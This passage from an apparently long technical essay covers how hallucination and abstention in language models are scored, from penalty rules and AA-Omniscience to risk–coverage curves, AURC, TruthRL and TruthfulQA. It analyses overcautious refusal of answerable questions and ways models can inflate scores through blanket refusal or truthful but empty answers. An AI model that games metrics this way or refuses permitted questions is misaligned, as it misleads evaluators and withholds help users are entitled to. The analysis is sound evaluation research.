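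So GPT-5-mini has some ability to tell which questions it will get right. The experiment doesn't show whether it is better at this than o4-mini, because o4-mini answered almost everything in both runs. Suppose o4-mini had answered only 36.8% of the questions, as GPT-5-mini did. If it chose them at random, it would get 7.8% of all questions right and 29.0% wrong. If it chose perfectly, it would get 20.6% right and 16.2% wrong. GPT-5-mini's 16.0% and 20.8% fall between these results, so o4-mini might do better or worse. Finding out would require a risk–coverage curve, which plots a model's error rate against the share of questions it answers.

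The refusal rate is also less stable than the table suggests. In OpenAI's own figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini, apparently the same model, declined 52% of SimpleQA questions instead of 63%. Kalai and colleagues used the default settings of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

### Four models and a consistency check

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the scoring rule affects which methods look worth adopting. They applied a simple method for reducing hallucination to four leading models of the time. Each model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it says it doesn't know.

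The table shows results on SimpleQA when the question includes no scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, and the last column gives the number of right answers lost for each wrong answer avoided.

| Model | Right / wrong without check | Right / wrong with check | Right lost per wrong avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% | 0.5 |
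| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% | 0.3 |

The check is worth using for anyone who minds a wrong answer more than half as much as they value a right one. With GPT-5, about 81% of the answers the check removed were wrong, compared with 47% of all the answers GPT-5 gave without it. But accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

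When the question stated the scoring rule, the method no longer lowered accuracy. With no penalty for errors, GPT-5 scored 0.50 without the method and 0.51 with it. With a one-point penalty, it scored 0.18 without the method and 0.30 with it. However, the no-penalty test used a different version of the method. Refusing makes no sense there, so when the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of declining. The result shows that the same basic idea can help under either rule, but it doesn't show that a check can withhold answers without lowering accuracy.

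The instruction to guess also narrowed the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. With no rule stated, GPT-5 was 49% accurate and Claude was 37% accurate. With the instruction, GPT-5 rose to 50% and Claude to 46%, which cut GPT-5's lead from 12 points to 4. Two thirds of the original lead had come from Claude declining more often.

Stating a rule does not ensure that a model follows it well. The models generally declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

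Terven and colleagues found a similar problem in Qwen3-14B, a small open model. They told it to answer only if its confidence exceeded 65% in one test and 85% in another. These thresholds are equivalent to wrong-answer penalties of about 1.9 and 5.7. The model still answered an average of 79% of TriviaQA questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong.

Results improved when the model's answers were left unchanged and a separate step decided which ones to show. When that step used the model's own confidence, adjusted to match how often it was right on other questions, the system answered 20.2% of the questions with an error rate of 23.0%. A selector trained to recognize wrong answers raised the share answered to 30.9% and lowered the error rate to 14.5%. Both versions chose from the same set of answers, so the improvement came entirely from being better at telling right answers from wrong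 ones.

The improvement carried over only partly to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. The selector still beat the adjusted confidence score on average, but it scored below a system that always declined to answer. The grading may have been too harsh, because it required an exact match with a listed answer. A person who reviewed a sample of responses with help from ChatGPT found that 40 of the 62 marked wrong were right. The sample was not representative, and correcting its grades did not change the main result on TriviaQA.

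### AA-Omniscience

The company Artificial Analysis built a benchmark that penalizes errors from the start. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but don't state the penalty. A grader then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues write these counts as *c*, *p*, *i* and *a*, and calculate two main scores:

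Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)

The index is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so it ranges from −100 to 100. At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues note that no real model came close to declining everything, since even the one that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could subtract half a point for an error instead of a full point. Answering would then raise a model's expected score whenever it was more than 33% likely to be right, rather than 50%.

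The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right, rather than by all questions or all answers given. The table shows why this rate is a poor guide to how far to trust an answer. The last two columns, and the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus, are calculated from the published figures and leave out partially correct answers.

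| Model at launch | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Right, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's because Haiku declined to answer far more often. When the models did answer, they were about equally likely to be right.

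The rate can even rise when a model learns something. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 40. Its hallucination rate is 10/50, or 20%. If it learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, it gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is then 10/20, or 50%. The number of errors has not changed, but the denominator includes 30 fewer refusals.

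This helps explain why very small models can top the ranking. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. GPT-6 Astra led the index with a score of 44.

#### Results in December 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses a harder version of the test that leaves out the questions most models had come to answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy (79%) and the index (67), which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and that its hallucination rate was about 57%. Its result is also labeled as allowing a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that, for the earlier Claude Fable 5, this meant Claude Opus 4.8 could answer if Fable's safeguards blocked a question, and Artificial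 Analysis included those answers in the score.

Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by the tiny LFM3-1.7B at 8%. Neither Gemini model is in the top three on net score, where third place is 64, so with a 4% hallucination rate their accuracy can be at most about 65%. A Gemini model at that limit would give about 14 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Claude Fable 5.2, but also about 11 fewer wrong ones. A user who minds an error at least 1.4 times as much as they value a right answer would then prefer Gemini, although Claude has the higher net score.

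Artificial Analysis also includes these results in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that always declined would therefore earn 5 of the 15 available points, about half as many as Claude Fable 5.2.

The combined score can also fall when a model learns more. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 refusals would score 10.04. These are Claude Fable 5.2's figures if none of its answers were partially correct. If the model learned the answers to five of the questions it declined, its score would fall to 9.65, because the rise in its hallucination rate would outweigh the gain in accuracy. Correcting five of its errors instead would raise its score to 11.21.

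### Questions with no answer

Every question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience has an answer, so a model always gives up a possible point when it refuses. A test can also include questions that the model should decline. *MARO* (2026) compares systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, using 90 questions that can be answered from the reports and 10 that can't. Each response earns between 0 and 2 points, and a clear refusal earns 2 on the unanswerable questions.

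System F refused all ten unanswerable questions, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones in each run. On the answerable questions alone, two other systems scored about 0.10 points higher than F. The ten unanswerable questions can move the overall average by up to 0.2 points, which is enough to reverse some rankings. A test designer could therefore make F look better or worse by changing the number of unanswerable questions.

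The average also doesn't show why F refused. In about half of its mistaken refusals, the system had retrieved at least one passage with relevant evidence, which the paper takes as a sign that F's instructions were too strict. In the rest, the search had not found the evidence. Reporting refusals separately for answerable and unanswerable questions reveals the first kind of error.

### How companies report refusals

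AI companies describe their models' test results in system cards, documents that accompany a release. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes three tests of factual knowledge without web search. Anthropic grades each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and its main measure, correct answers minus incorrect ones, is close to the scoring in AA-Omniscience.

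A net score discourages careless guessing but can hide a large change in behavior. A model with 40 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 40 refusals has the same net score as one with 60 right answers, 40 wrong ones and no refusals. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 avoids this ambiguity by reporting the model's lower abstention rate along with its net score.

OpenAI's 2025 system cards for o4-mini and GPT-5 include error rates, while Kalai and colleagues cite Google's 2025 announcement of Gemini 3 as an example of using SimpleQA accuracy as a headline result. When they tested Gemini 3 Pro without stating a scoring rule, it declined only about 1% of the questions, so its accuracy was a fair measure of its knowledge but did not show whether it could recognize its own errors.

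A system card that gives the shares of correct, incorrect and unanswered questions lets readers calculate any of these scores using the penalty that suits their purpose. Adding the accuracy from a second run, in which the model has to guess, would show how much of a change between two versions comes from knowledge and how much from declining to answer.

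## Comparing error rates at the same share of questions answered

Making GPT-5-mini and o4-mini guess did not show which model is better at recognizing its own wrong answers. Researchers in the field now called selective prediction worked out how to answer such questions long before language models existed.

### Selective prediction

A selective system has three parts. A predictor answers every question. A confidence score ranks the answers, ideally with the right ones above the wrong ones. The system then shows the answers whose scores reach a threshold and withholds the rest.

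*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best rule for deciding when a system should withhold an answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and *d* for withholding an answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so the system should show it when *p* is at least 1 − *d*. The paper also shows how to calculate this ideal system's error rate from how often it withholds answers at each threshold.

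Two numbers describe how a selective system performs:

coverage *c* = questions answered ÷ all questions

risk *r* = wrong answers ÷ questions answered

A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence score is informative, usually lowers risk too. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) named this the risk–coverage trade-off.

Chow's rule needs true probabilities, but a curve of risk against coverage needs only a good ranking of answers. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a score can be calibrated without ranking answers well, or the reverse. A score is calibrated if, for example, answers scored at 60% are right 60% of the time. A model that scores every answer at 60% and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't distinguish right answers from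 wrong ones. A model that scores its right answers at 2% and its wrong ones at 1% is badly calibrated but separates them perfectly.

### A curve from ten questions

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets four wrong. The table shows its answers one at a time, starting with the most confident.

| Answers shown | Latest answer | Coverage | Wrong so far | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
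| 2 | Right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | Wrong | 30% | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | Right | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | Right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | Right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | Wrong | 70% | 2 | 29% |
| 8 | Right | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | Wrong | 90% | 3 | 33% |
| 10 | Wrong | 100% | 4 | 40% |

The pairs of coverage and risk form the risk–coverage curve, the trade-off curve for question answering. The curve does not have to be smooth. Here, tightening the threshold so that the model gives three answers instead of six would double the risk.

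The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. With *N* questions, it is the average of the *N* risks:

AURC = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ)/*N*

In the example, AURC is 0.222. A perfect ranking of the same ten answers would give 0.113, and a random one would give 0.40 on average, the same as the model's overall error rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as an estimate of the risk a user would face at a randomly chosen coverage.

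Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, measured how the error rate changed with the share of questions answered, using Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, and 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. When the model answered 98.7% of the questions, 23.6% of its answers were wrong. With a stricter threshold on its stated confidence, it answered 63.7% of the questions and got 9.4% of those wrong.

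Ortiz then reduced the evidence from about 18 frames per video to six. The model's median confidence stayed at 0.9, and Ortiz concludes that the model cannot detect when it lacks the information to answer. But at the same confidence threshold, risk was still about 9%, while coverage dropped to 53.7%. When evidence gets worse, a useful confidence score should reduce how often the model answers and keep the error rate unchanged, so the result is better than the median suggests.

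### From curves to penalty scores

Any point on the curve also has a penalty score like those in the previous section. Terven and colleagues give a right answer 1 − *t* points, a wrong one −*t* and a refusal 0, so that answering pays when the chance of being right is above *t*. A system with coverage *c* and risk *r* then has an average score of

*U* = *c*(1 − *r*)(1 − *t*) − *crt* = *c* × (1 − *r* − *t*)

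The score is positive only if the share of answers that are right, 1 − *r*, is greater than *t*. Dividing *U* by 1 − *t* gives the earlier score in which an error loses *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

The best operating point depends on *t*. In the ten-question example, the model should show eight answers if *t* is 30%, six if it is 60% and two if it is 90%. The formula can also compare systems with different coverage. One of the two hypothetical models from earlier answers 5% of questions with a risk of 1%, and the other answers 80% with a risk of 10%. The second scores higher unless *t* is above about 89%, meaning that a user minds an error more than eight times as much as they value a right answer.

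Terven and colleagues' results at their looser threshold, 65%, allow a nearly matched comparison. On TriviaQA, the filter based on the model's own confidence answered 40.2% of the questions with a risk of 23.0%, and the trained selector answered about 40.9% with a risk of 16.2%. Their scores are 0.402 × (1 − 0.230 − 0.65) = 0.048 and 0.409 × (1 − 0.162 − 0.65) = 0.077. The selector's lower risk did not come from answering fewer questions, since it answered slightly more.

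### Problems with the area under the curve

AURC depends on both how many answers a system gets right and how well it ranks them by confidence, two abilities that this kind of comparison is meant to separate. A system that gets four of ten answers wrong and ranks those four last has an AURC of 0.113. A system that gets only one wrong but ranks it sixth has an AURC of 0.065. The second system has the better (lower) score, although the first is better at recognizing its errors. For this reason, *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, reports a relative AURC meant to isolate the quality of the ranking.

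Another fix, called excess AURC, subtracts the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same answers would have, which leaves 0.109 in the ten-question example. But *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which excess AURC still depended on the model's accuracy.

Traub and colleagues mainly object that AURC gives too much weight to a few confident errors. Among *N* questions, a wrong answer ranked *k*th by confidence counts in the risk at *k* answers and in every risk after that, so it adds (1/*k* + … + 1/*N*)/*N* to the area. With ten questions, a wrong answer adds 0.293 if ranked first and 0.010 if ranked last. With 1,000 questions, a wrong answer ranked first adds about 7,500 times as much as one ranked last.

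This weighting can make a system look better even when it has gotten worse in both respects. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one.

| System | Answers, most confident first | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| Y | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.100 |
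| Z | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

System Z gets more answers wrong than System X, and its confidence scores are worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Z still has a lower (better) area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) because the answer X is most confident in is wrong, and that error counts toward X's error rate at every share of questions answered.

Traub and colleagues propose AUGRC, which replaces risk with the number of wrong answers shown divided by *all* questions. A model can lower that share by refusing, but averaging it over every coverage removes the loophole, since each system has to pass through the same coverages. With accuracy *a*,

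AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)²/2

so a gain in either accuracy or ranking always improves the score.

In a test of 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. In one case, a system scored better on AURC than another despite having lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking. The other system's most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabeled images. Mistakes in the reference answers to factual questions would have the same effect, because a well-informed model confidently gives the true answer and the grader marks it wrong.

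AURC's emphasis still suits some users, such as those who plan to rely only on a system's most confident tenth of answers. For them, Y is better than X, although the two have the same AUGRC. If users know their intended coverage, the risk at that coverage is more useful than either AURC or AUGRC.

AURC and AUGRC, when calculated from right and wrong answers, also treat all errors as equally harmful. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 15,000 questions its own penalty *L* for a wrong answer. Judge models looked at four questions at a time and picked the ones where a failure would do the most and the least harm. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L*, and declining an answerable question loses 2. Answering such a question therefore scores at least as well on average as declining it when the chance of being right is at least (*L* − 2)/(1 + *L*), which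 is 86% for a penalty of 20. When the penalty is 2 or less, this is true whatever the chance of being right.

Lei and colleagues use these points to calculate an area called UtilityAUC, which can separate two equally accurate systems whose errors differ in severity. In their main comparison of 20 models, however, the only confidence score was whether the model answered or declined. The areas therefore depend on each model's usual operating point and can't show whether a model would do better with a different threshold.

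AURC comparisons are cleanest when the answers stay fixed and only the confidence scores change. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) made such comparisons with small open models on multiple-choice questions. For Qwen-7B on difficult science questions, Phalod replaced a score based on the probability of the answer's words with one from asking the model whether its answer was correct. AURC fell from 0.364 to 0.143, and AUROC rose from 0.555 to 0.886. The answers were identical, so all of the improvement came from ranking them better. The same change made the ranking worse for TinyLlama on questions about common misconceptions, where AUROC fell from 0.562 to 0.363.

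Phalod's AURC also starts from an artificial point with zero coverage and 100% risk, which would raise the ten-question example's score from 0.222 to 0.252. The difference almost disappears with a thousand questions, but it can matter on small tests.

### When a system answers very few questions

Measured risk becomes unreliable at low coverage because so few answers remain. At Terven and colleagues' stricter threshold of 85%, the filter based on the model's own confidence let through two TriviaQA answers, both right, and one NQ-Open answer, which was wrong. Its measured risk was therefore 0% on TriviaQA and 100% on NQ-Open. With a 95% confidence bound, two right answers out of two are compatible with a true error rate as high as 78%. To show with the same confidence that the risk is below 5%, a system would need 59 consecutive correct answers.

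The penalty score is less sensitive to this problem because it multiplies by coverage. On TriviaQA, the filter scored 0.00015 points per question with its two right answers. The selector, which answered 20.9% of the questions with a risk of 11.3%, scored 0.0078.

### Splitting a lower error rate into two abilities

A model trained to abstain gives a single point instead of a curve, because it produces no answers to the questions it declines and loosening a threshold can't recover them. To judge such a model, Zhang and colleagues take the model as it was before training, let it answer every question, and keep only its most confident answers, enough to match the trained model's coverage. They then compare the two models' risks.

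They also trace where any difference comes from by following each question. Suppose the starting model answers all *N* questions and gets a share *r*₀ of them wrong. After the intervention, the system answers *cN* questions. It may have corrected some of the original errors, broken some of the original right answers, and withheld some of each. The number of wrong answers that remain is

wrong after = wrong before − (corrected − broken) − wrong answers withheld

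Dividing by the *cN* questions answered gives the risk:

*r*(*c*) = *r*₀/*c* − *G*ₐₙₛ − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *G*_dis

- *r*₀/*c* is the risk if every withheld answer had been right, the worst possible choice.
- *G*ₐₙₛ, which measures the gain in answering ability, is the number of corrected answers minus the number of broken ones, divided by the questions answered.
- *G*_dis, which measures distinguishing ability, is the share of withheld questions that the starting model had wrong.

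If the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, its error rate *r*₀ is 40%. If 30 of the 100 answers are then withheld, coverage *c* is 0.7, so *r*₀/*c* is 57.1% and (1 − *c*)/*c* is 0.43.

| What changes | Wrong answers withheld | Wrong answers left | *G*_dis | *G*ₐₙₛ | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold 30 at random (average) | 12 | 28 | 40% | 0 | 40.0% |
| Withhold mostly wrong answers | 24 | 16 | 80% | 0 | 22.9% |
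| The same, with five net corrections | 24 | 11 | 80% | 7.1% | 15.7% |
| Withhold only wrong answers | 30 | 10 | 100% | 0 | 14.3% |

Random withholding lowers the number of wrong answers from 40 to 28, so a score based on all questions would improve. The error rate among answered questions stays at 40%, because the system withholds right answers in the same proportion. Five net corrections help nearly as much here as perfect selection would.

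The relative importance of the two abilities depends on coverage. One point of *G*ₐₙₛ always lowers the risk by one point, while one point of *G*_dis lowers it by 0.43 points at 70% coverage, one point at 50% and four points at 20%. A cautious system's risk therefore depends much more on choosing the right questions to answer.

Declining the right number of questions does not show that a model declined the right ones. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger model (*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*). One version of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of math problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, and random choices at the same rates would have been right about 71% of the time. A version trained by a different method made the right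 decision on 87.8% of problems.

*G*ₐₙₛ can also be negative. Yang and colleagues' simplest training method taught models to output only the decision, and it left them with an average of 34% of their original math performance. Comparing only the decisions would miss that loss.

### Does abstention training teach a model when to abstain?

The main abstention-trained model in Zhang and colleagues' tests is TruthRL, which learns through rewards both to answer correctly and to say "I don't know". They compared it with four ways of filtering the starting model's answers:

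- **Word probability:** the average log-probability that the model gave to the words of its answer.
- **P(True):** the probability that the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct.
- **Semantic entropy:** the model answers the question ten more times, and a grouping step puts answers with the same meaning together. If all ten agree, the entropy is zero. If they split into many groups, it is high and the system withholds the answer.
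- **A probe:** a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether the answer is right, after training on answers with known grades.

One of Zhang and colleagues' cases closely resembles the 100-question example. Qwen2.5-7B got about 40% of TriviaQA questions wrong when it answered everything. After TruthRL training, it answered 72.7% of them. The starting error rate and some of the risks below come from putting their published figures into their formula.

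| System at 72.7% coverage | *G*_dis | *G*ₐₙₛ | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, random withholding | 39.8% | 0 | 39.8% |
| Starting model, word probability | 43.8% | 0 | 38.3% |
| Starting model, P(True) | 75.4% | 0 | 26.4% |
| Starting model, semantic entropy | 86.8% | 0 | 22.1% |
| TruthRL | 86.2% | 6.1% | 16.2% |

Semantic entropy is slightly better than TruthRL at selecting which answers to withhold, but TruthRL still has the lower risk because it gives more correct answers. TruthRL seems to have learned a great deal about when to abstain only when compared with word probability, which is barely better than chance here.

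The averages across three models and three question sets follow the same pattern. *G*_dis was 59.47% with word probability, 74.84% with P(True) and 84.64% with semantic entropy, compared with 84.29% for TruthRL. TruthRL's *G*ₐₙₛ was positive in all nine combinations of model and question set and averaged 5.07%. TruthRL had a lower risk than the starting model with semantic entropy in eight of the nine. The exception was Qwen3-8B on questions about obscure facts, where coverage was only 20%. At that coverage, semantic entropy's one-point lead in *G*_dis reduced risk by about four points, which outweighed TruthRL's small gain in answering.

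So most of what TruthRL gained over a well-filtered starting model came from better answers. The training may still have taught the model something about abstaining, since TruthRL decides whether to abstain within a single response, while semantic entropy needs ten extra responses to make its estimate. *G*_dis also scores each refusal by what the *starting* model would have said, so if training taught the model an answer that it then withheld, the refusal would count as a success.

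#### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

If the advantage comes from better answers, ordinary training for accuracy followed by a filter should do about as well. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training the same starting models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then filtering their answers. They also included two other kinds of abstention training: R-Tuning, which teaches a model from examples to state whether it is sure, and UCPO, a variant of reward-based training. Each row of the table compares the systems' average risk over the nine cases at the coverage of that row's abstention-trained model.

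| Abstention-trained model | Its own risk | Starting model, semantic entropy | Starting model, probe | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

At equal coverage, training with R-Tuning or UCPO gave worse results on average than simply filtering the starting model. TruthRL did much better. The accuracy-trained model with a probe had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 points, counting two more versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining.

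The results behind that average vary widely by model. On Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers, accuracy training with a probe beat TruthRL by 5.05 points. On the other two models, it was 0.30 points worse on average. These results support using accuracy training and a filter as the baseline for judging abstention training, but they don't establish that the baseline is generally better.

Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every case, but it often made the model's own confidence a worse guide to whether its answers were correct, especially for Llama 3.1 8B. AURC still improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and confidence score, including many in which the ranking of answers by confidence had become worse. In those cases, a lower AURC did not mean better judgment about when to answer. The probe worsened less than the other scores, probably because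 Zhang and colleagues refitted it after the training.

Another experiment added a probe to TruthRL, using Qwen3-8B. The probe can only withhold more of TruthRL's answers, so the results only cover the part of the curve below TruthRL's usual coverage. On one of the three question sets, TruthRL with a probe did about as well as accuracy training with a probe. On the other two, it was sometimes better at low coverage and worse near TruthRL's usual coverage.

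These results come from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answering short questions from memory. Each model was trained and tested on questions from the same set. Terven and colleagues' selector beat the alternative on TriviaQA but scored lower on a second set than refusing every question would have, which suggests that filters may do less well on unfamiliar questions. The balance between the two abilities could also differ for larger models or for questions that come with documents.

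The grading is a smaller concern. The judge model's grades matched human grades on 91% of 300 sampled outputs, and in 25 of the 27 disagreements the judge model had not credited a right answer, so the published risks are probably a little too high. Zhang and colleagues also dropped every question on which at least one system produced an unusable output, partly to avoid penalizing the starting models, which produced most of the unusable outputs.

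### Longer reasoning and the willingness to answer

Zhao and colleagues also followed individual questions in their study of longer reasoning. They gave 14 models from 2025 three sets of factual questions, varied how long each model thought before answering, and told most models to answer only if they were sure. In most cases, longer thinking improved accuracy little. o4-mini's accuracy hardly changed when its reasoning became eight times longer.

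The share of all questions answered wrongly did change, rising in some cases and falling in others. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues took the questions that a model answered wrongly at only one of the two effort levels and checked whether it answered correctly or refused at the other.

| Model on SimpleQA | Wrong answers with more thinking | What the other response was |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 mini | Down 4.4 points | 93.1% refusals |
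| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Down over 12 points | 88.8% refusals |
| gpt-oss-20b | Up 25 points | 95.0% refusals |

Very little of Grok-3 mini's reduction in wrong answers came from answering better, but it might still have come from the model getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Checking this would require knowing how many right answers it also withheld, which the analysis can't show because it covers only questions with a wrong answer at one of the two levels. Accuracy showed no consistent trend, which suggests that the model withheld mainly wrong answers. But withholding answers at random on this scale would lower accuracy by only a point or two, and the accuracy results can't rule out a drop that small.

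More thinking led gpt-oss-20b to attempt many questions it had previously declined, and nearly all the new wrong answers came from those questions. The short-thinking version had been right to decline most of them. If accuracy stayed about the same, the extra errors would lower the longer-thinking version's penalty score by about 0.125 at a threshold of 50%.

Zhao and colleagues argue that thinking can't supply an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, because the model only reworks what it learned in training. They also suspect that longer reasoning reinforces a model's first guess. The better evidence for this is that wrong answers kept recurring in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on SimpleQA, often next to invented supporting details. The timing of the wrong answers is weaker evidence. They first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% of the way through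 at high effort, but the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer appeared after about three times as much text.

Lei and colleagues' results for 2026 models are more favorable to reasoning. Half of their questions have no proper answer, so any attempt to answer one of these counts as wrong. The table gives coverage and risk, calculated from their published rates, with thinking off and with thinking on (at the highest setting for GPT-5.6 Luna).

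| Model | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.9% → 66.8% | 44.2% → 42.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.2% → 63.6% | 41.3% → 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 53.5% → 57.7% | 36.7% → 35.0% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 49.9% → 68.9% | 39.4% → 46.6% |

All four models answered more questions when they could think. If a model had only lowered its threshold for answering, its risk would normally rise, because the added answers would be the ones it was least sure of. The risk fell slightly for three of the four, so thinking probably improved their answers. The benchmark tests more than factual recall, which may be why reasoning helped more here than in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

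MiMo V2.5 is the unclear case. For every 100 questions, thinking added about seven right answers and 12 wrong ones. The model may have moved along its old risk-coverage curve, or it may have become worse at declining. Filtering the thinking version's answers down to 49.9% coverage and comparing their risk with the non-thinking version's 39.4% would show which.

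## Hedged and vaguer answers

A model can avoid being wrong without declining to answer. It can say something true but useless, add "possibly" to a claim, or give a decade instead of a year. A grader that checks only for false statements rewards all of these answers.

### Truthful answers that say nothing

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception or superstition, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?" An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" and "You smash a mirror" both count. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful, so Lin and colleagues also judge whether each answer is informative, meaning it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. They report the share of answers that are both truthful and informative.

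| Model | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, ordinary prompt | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, cautious prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| UnifiedQA, smallest version | 58.0% | 49.2% | 8.0% |

A cautious prompt told GPT-3 to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. Truthfulness rose by 38 points, but the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by only 3. The smallest UnifiedQA model, with about 1/3,000 as many parameters as GPT-3, ties with it on truthfulness, mostly by giving answers that don't address the question.

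With the prompt, though, GPT-3's false answers fell by 38 points while its useful true answers rose slightly, so on balance the non-answers replaced false ones. This result is close to intervention B in the worked example, and a user would probably prefer the cautious version.

Many later studies multiply the truthful and informative rates instead of counting the answers that are both. The product is accurate only if the two are unrelated, and they aren't, because an uninformative answer is nearly always truthful. For GPT-3, the product would have risen from 19.9% to 36.8%, five times the real gain. When a paper gives only the two rates, a better estimate is

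truthful + informative − 100%

which is exact if every uninformative answer is truthful. It gives 18.0% and 21.4% for GPT-3, almost the same as the true figures.

### Inference-time intervention

This matters for judging inference-time intervention (ITI), a steering method that Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed on TruthfulQA:

1. Give the model questions followed by true or false answers, and record the output of each attention head at the last token.
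2. For each head, train a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones. Keep the heads whose classifiers are most accurate.
3. In each of these heads, find the direction *θ* that leads from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones.
4. While the model writes, change each selected head's output *x* to *x* + *ασθ* at every token. Here *σ* is how much the head's output normally varies in that direction, and *α* sets the strength.

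ITI raised the product score of Alpaca, a small open model, from 32.5% to 65.1%, which the paper's abstract reports as truthfulness. The next table separates the score's two parts for three models of about 7 billion parameters each. Informativeness is calculated from the published scores, and the last column from the formula above.

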